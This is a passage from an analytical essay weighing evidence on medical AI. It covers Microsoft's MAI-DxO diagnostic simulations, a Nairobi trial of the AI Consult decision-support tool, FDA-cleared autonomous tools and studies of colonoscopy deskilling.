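Microsoft published a study in *Science* in October 2026 comparing generalist physicians with MAI-DxO, its system that coordinates several AI agents to ask questions, order tests and discuss possible diagnoses. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The physicians, who could consult reference materials, got 36.1% right. On 325 emergency cases that were more ordinary, MAI-DxO got 80.3% right and the physicians got 46.8%.

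These gaps are too large to dismiss. The emergency cases matter more for everyday care, because journals choose cases that are unusual and instructive. In practice, specialists or whole teams would usually handle the hardest cases, and UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that the comparison included neither. GPT-5 with a short prompt got 78.9% of the journal cases right without the rest of the system, so much of the AI's performance came from the underlying model.

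The gap between AI and physicians differs in other studies. In a 2026 *Nature* study that Gupta describes, the MIRA system correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases in simulated records, compared with 78.1% for physicians. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that physicians matched or beat AI in some recent studies, including on cases with atypical features.

The way these simulations supply information also favours the AI. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of Microsoft's work, explains the method. The doctor or AI starts with a short description of the case and must request every other finding from another model, the gatekeeper. This is more realistic than handing over the full case, because the diagnostician has to decide what to ask.

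The gatekeeper still answers from a finished record. Someone has already felt the abdomen, noticed the rash and written down the findings. A real patient may forget a symptom or misunderstand the question. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, LLMs that could identify a condition from a full description often failed to do so in conversation. The simulation tests how the AI reasons about information that other people collected, so it cannot measure how much the AI would miss if it had to collect the information itself.

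Microsoft plans to test part of this at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients who agree will use the system alongside their normal care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions.

### What can the clinician add?

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians, answered the *JAMA* essay within days. In a new framework written with the Digital Medicine Society, the AMA says that technology will change individual tasks but that physicians' main responsibilities will last. Advisory Board's *AI and physicians* (2026) lists five, including human connection, clinical judgement and responsible use of technology. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Axios that physicians have to stay in the loop and questioned whether performing a diagnostic test counts as practising medicine (*Doctors argue their role in the age of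 AI*, 2026).

Whyte is right that a diagnosis is only part of care. A patient may not be able to afford the best treatment, or may not want it. But this does not answer the essay's narrower claim about the mental tasks that AI can do. A patient could get a diagnosis from an AI and discuss what to do about it with a doctor who had not tried to correct the diagnosis. Both sides also have something to gain. The AMA represents doctors, whose work is in question, while one of the essay's authors runs an AI health company and another has invested in it and in OpenAI.

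Jolene Ackerson, a consultant and former physician assistant in intensive care, gives a better reason to keep clinicians involved. Writing for Advisory Board, she recalls patients whose scans and coma scores had not changed, but something about them seemed wrong to her. She says she acted on that instinct each time and that the outcome would otherwise have been different.

People remember the hunches that proved right, so stories like these cannot show how often such instincts help. But clinicians do sometimes notice things the software was never given, and hospitals could measure how much this adds with the method Guo and colleagues propose. This information could also reach the decision through the AI if, for example, a nurse recorded that a patient looks grey, though it is hard to record a feeling you cannot yet put into words.

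Ackerson also argues that someone has to answer for the outcome when an algorithm produces confident but wrong output. This is a good reason to settle who is responsible, but making a doctor responsible does not ensure that she catches the error. If she had no realistic chance of noticing it, blaming her does not protect patients and gives the developer less reason to prevent the next one. Axios reports that who would be liable for AI errors remains largely unsettled. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA considers assessing generative AI devices much as physicians are assessed.

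Clinicians can also supervise an AI without reviewing each output. In 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, which tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. According to Gupta, clinicians set the targets and limits, and the software can withhold advice or send the patient for help. The task suits an AI because the main input is a number, and the next reading soon shows whether the dose worked. Emanuel and colleagues cite a 2023 randomised trial that, unlike most of their evidence, involved real patients. Those who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

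In Europe, a system called ChestLink reports some normal chest X-rays with no radiologist involved, and radiologists read the rest. *Beyond autonomy* reports that the system has a sensitivity of 99.9% and handles 36.4% of normal X-rays alone. Agarwal and colleagues proposed a similar division, with people reading the X-rays on which the AI is less sure.

### Better decisions in Kenya, but no clear fall in treatment failures

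Few trials have measured whether patients fare better when their clinician has an LLM. The largest so far, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, provide most of the care. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with an LLM tool called AI Consult and 51 to work without it.

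AI Consult has the AI check the clinician, which reverses the usual arrangement. The clinician types notes as usual while GPT-4o reads them in the background, and a red alert appears if something looks wrong or harmful. In Michigan Public (2026), a clinician named Njeri says she would have sent one child home on any other day. After the AI's prompt, she referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment.

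A panel of experts reviewed notes from 2,000 visits. The odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the AI, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. The panel could judge only what officers had written, and the AI also made the notes more thorough, so some of the improvement may be in how officers recorded their decisions.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which experts judged case by case. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with the AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the AI (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the difference was not statistically significant.

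The raw and adjusted figures give opposite results because the two groups of patients came from different mixes of clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the AI and 401 saw one without it. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. The adjusted figures are the fairer comparison because they account for differences between clinics and between officers.

The AI may have made a difference to patients that the trial was too small to detect. If it had prevented a quarter of the failures, its group would have had about 70 instead of 94. Chance alone typically shifts the gap between two such counts by about 14, so the trial would have missed a one-quarter reduction more often than not. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than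 100,000 patients.

Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician writes down, so better decisions have little room to improve outcomes. Two weeks is also too short to see the benefit of treating high blood pressure. An earlier study at the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the AI. Those figures count errors, so they don't show that 16% fewer patients were harmed.

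Clinicians' responses to the red alerts support the concern in the essay about human involvement. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the alerts and rated the AI's advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the officer's decision unjustified in 72% of cases. At least two thirds of those decisions came from officers who had followed some or all of the advice, so the usual problem was probably that officers acted on only part of it.

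These officers seem to have relied on the AI too little. That does not show that the AI should have treated the patients alone, because its information all came from officers who had questioned and examined them. The trial did not test letting the AI decide, or requiring officers to justify ignoring an alert. The clinics also belonged to one private network with regular audits, so the AI might help more where standards of care are lower. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* adds that nobody yet knows whether the findings apply to richer countries.

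### Will clinicians keep the skill to check?

How well a clinician can check the AI depends on the clinician's own skill, and people may lose skills they stop using. Most of the evidence on this loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the procedure. Doctors look mainly for adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and the standard measure of their skill is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one.

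Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. In colonoscopies without AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it and 22.4% in the three months after (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

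*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers found no clear change in the doctors' detection without AI.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
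| Colonoscopies without AI | 1,443 | 3,274 |
| Later measurement | On days without AI, while the centres were using it | After the AI was gone |
| What counted | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Detection before AI | 28.4% | Experienced 28.3%, less experienced 31.9% |
| Detection afterwards | 22.4% | Experienced 27.2%, less experienced 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the difference in timing explains the results. A doctor who has AI on Monday but not on Tuesday may still wait on Tuesday for the software to mark something. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the screen when they had AI. If the loss comes from a habit of this kind, it may disappear once the AI is permanently removed. That would be of little help to a hospital that keeps its AI, because its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish ones.

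Other explanations are possible. The Norwegian study excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it could not detect a decline that affected only the smallest ones. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change, which suggests that doctors may mostly have missed less dangerous growths. AI also did not improve detection by the experienced Norwegian doctors while they had it. They may have paid it little attention and so never come to rely on it.

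Neither result is certain. The Polish study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so season or a change in the kind of patient could have contributed to the decline, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out. Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male, although the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. In Norway, three of the six experienced doctors got worse and three got better, and the confidence interval for the group includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

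The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps more often while they had AI, in 39.5% of colonoscopies. Once they no longer had it, their rate was 36.3%, but after adjustment this was almost the same as before they first used it. The AI helped them while it was on, but there was no clear sign that they learned from it. Several of them did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest lasting effect.

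Some loss of unaided skill may be acceptable in exchange for better detection with AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals also found higher detection with AI, whatever the doctor's skill. If a centre's detection rate rose by 8.1 points with the AI on and fell by 6 points with it off, the centre would find more adenomas overall if it used the AI in more than about 43% of colonoscopies.

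That calculation covers how many adenomas the doctor and the AI find together. A doctor who is supposed to check the AI also has to spot the growths it misses, and neither study measured whether doctors became worse at that. The closest available measure is how well doctors detect adenomas without the AI, but a doctor may search less thoroughly when the AI is running than when she knows it is off.
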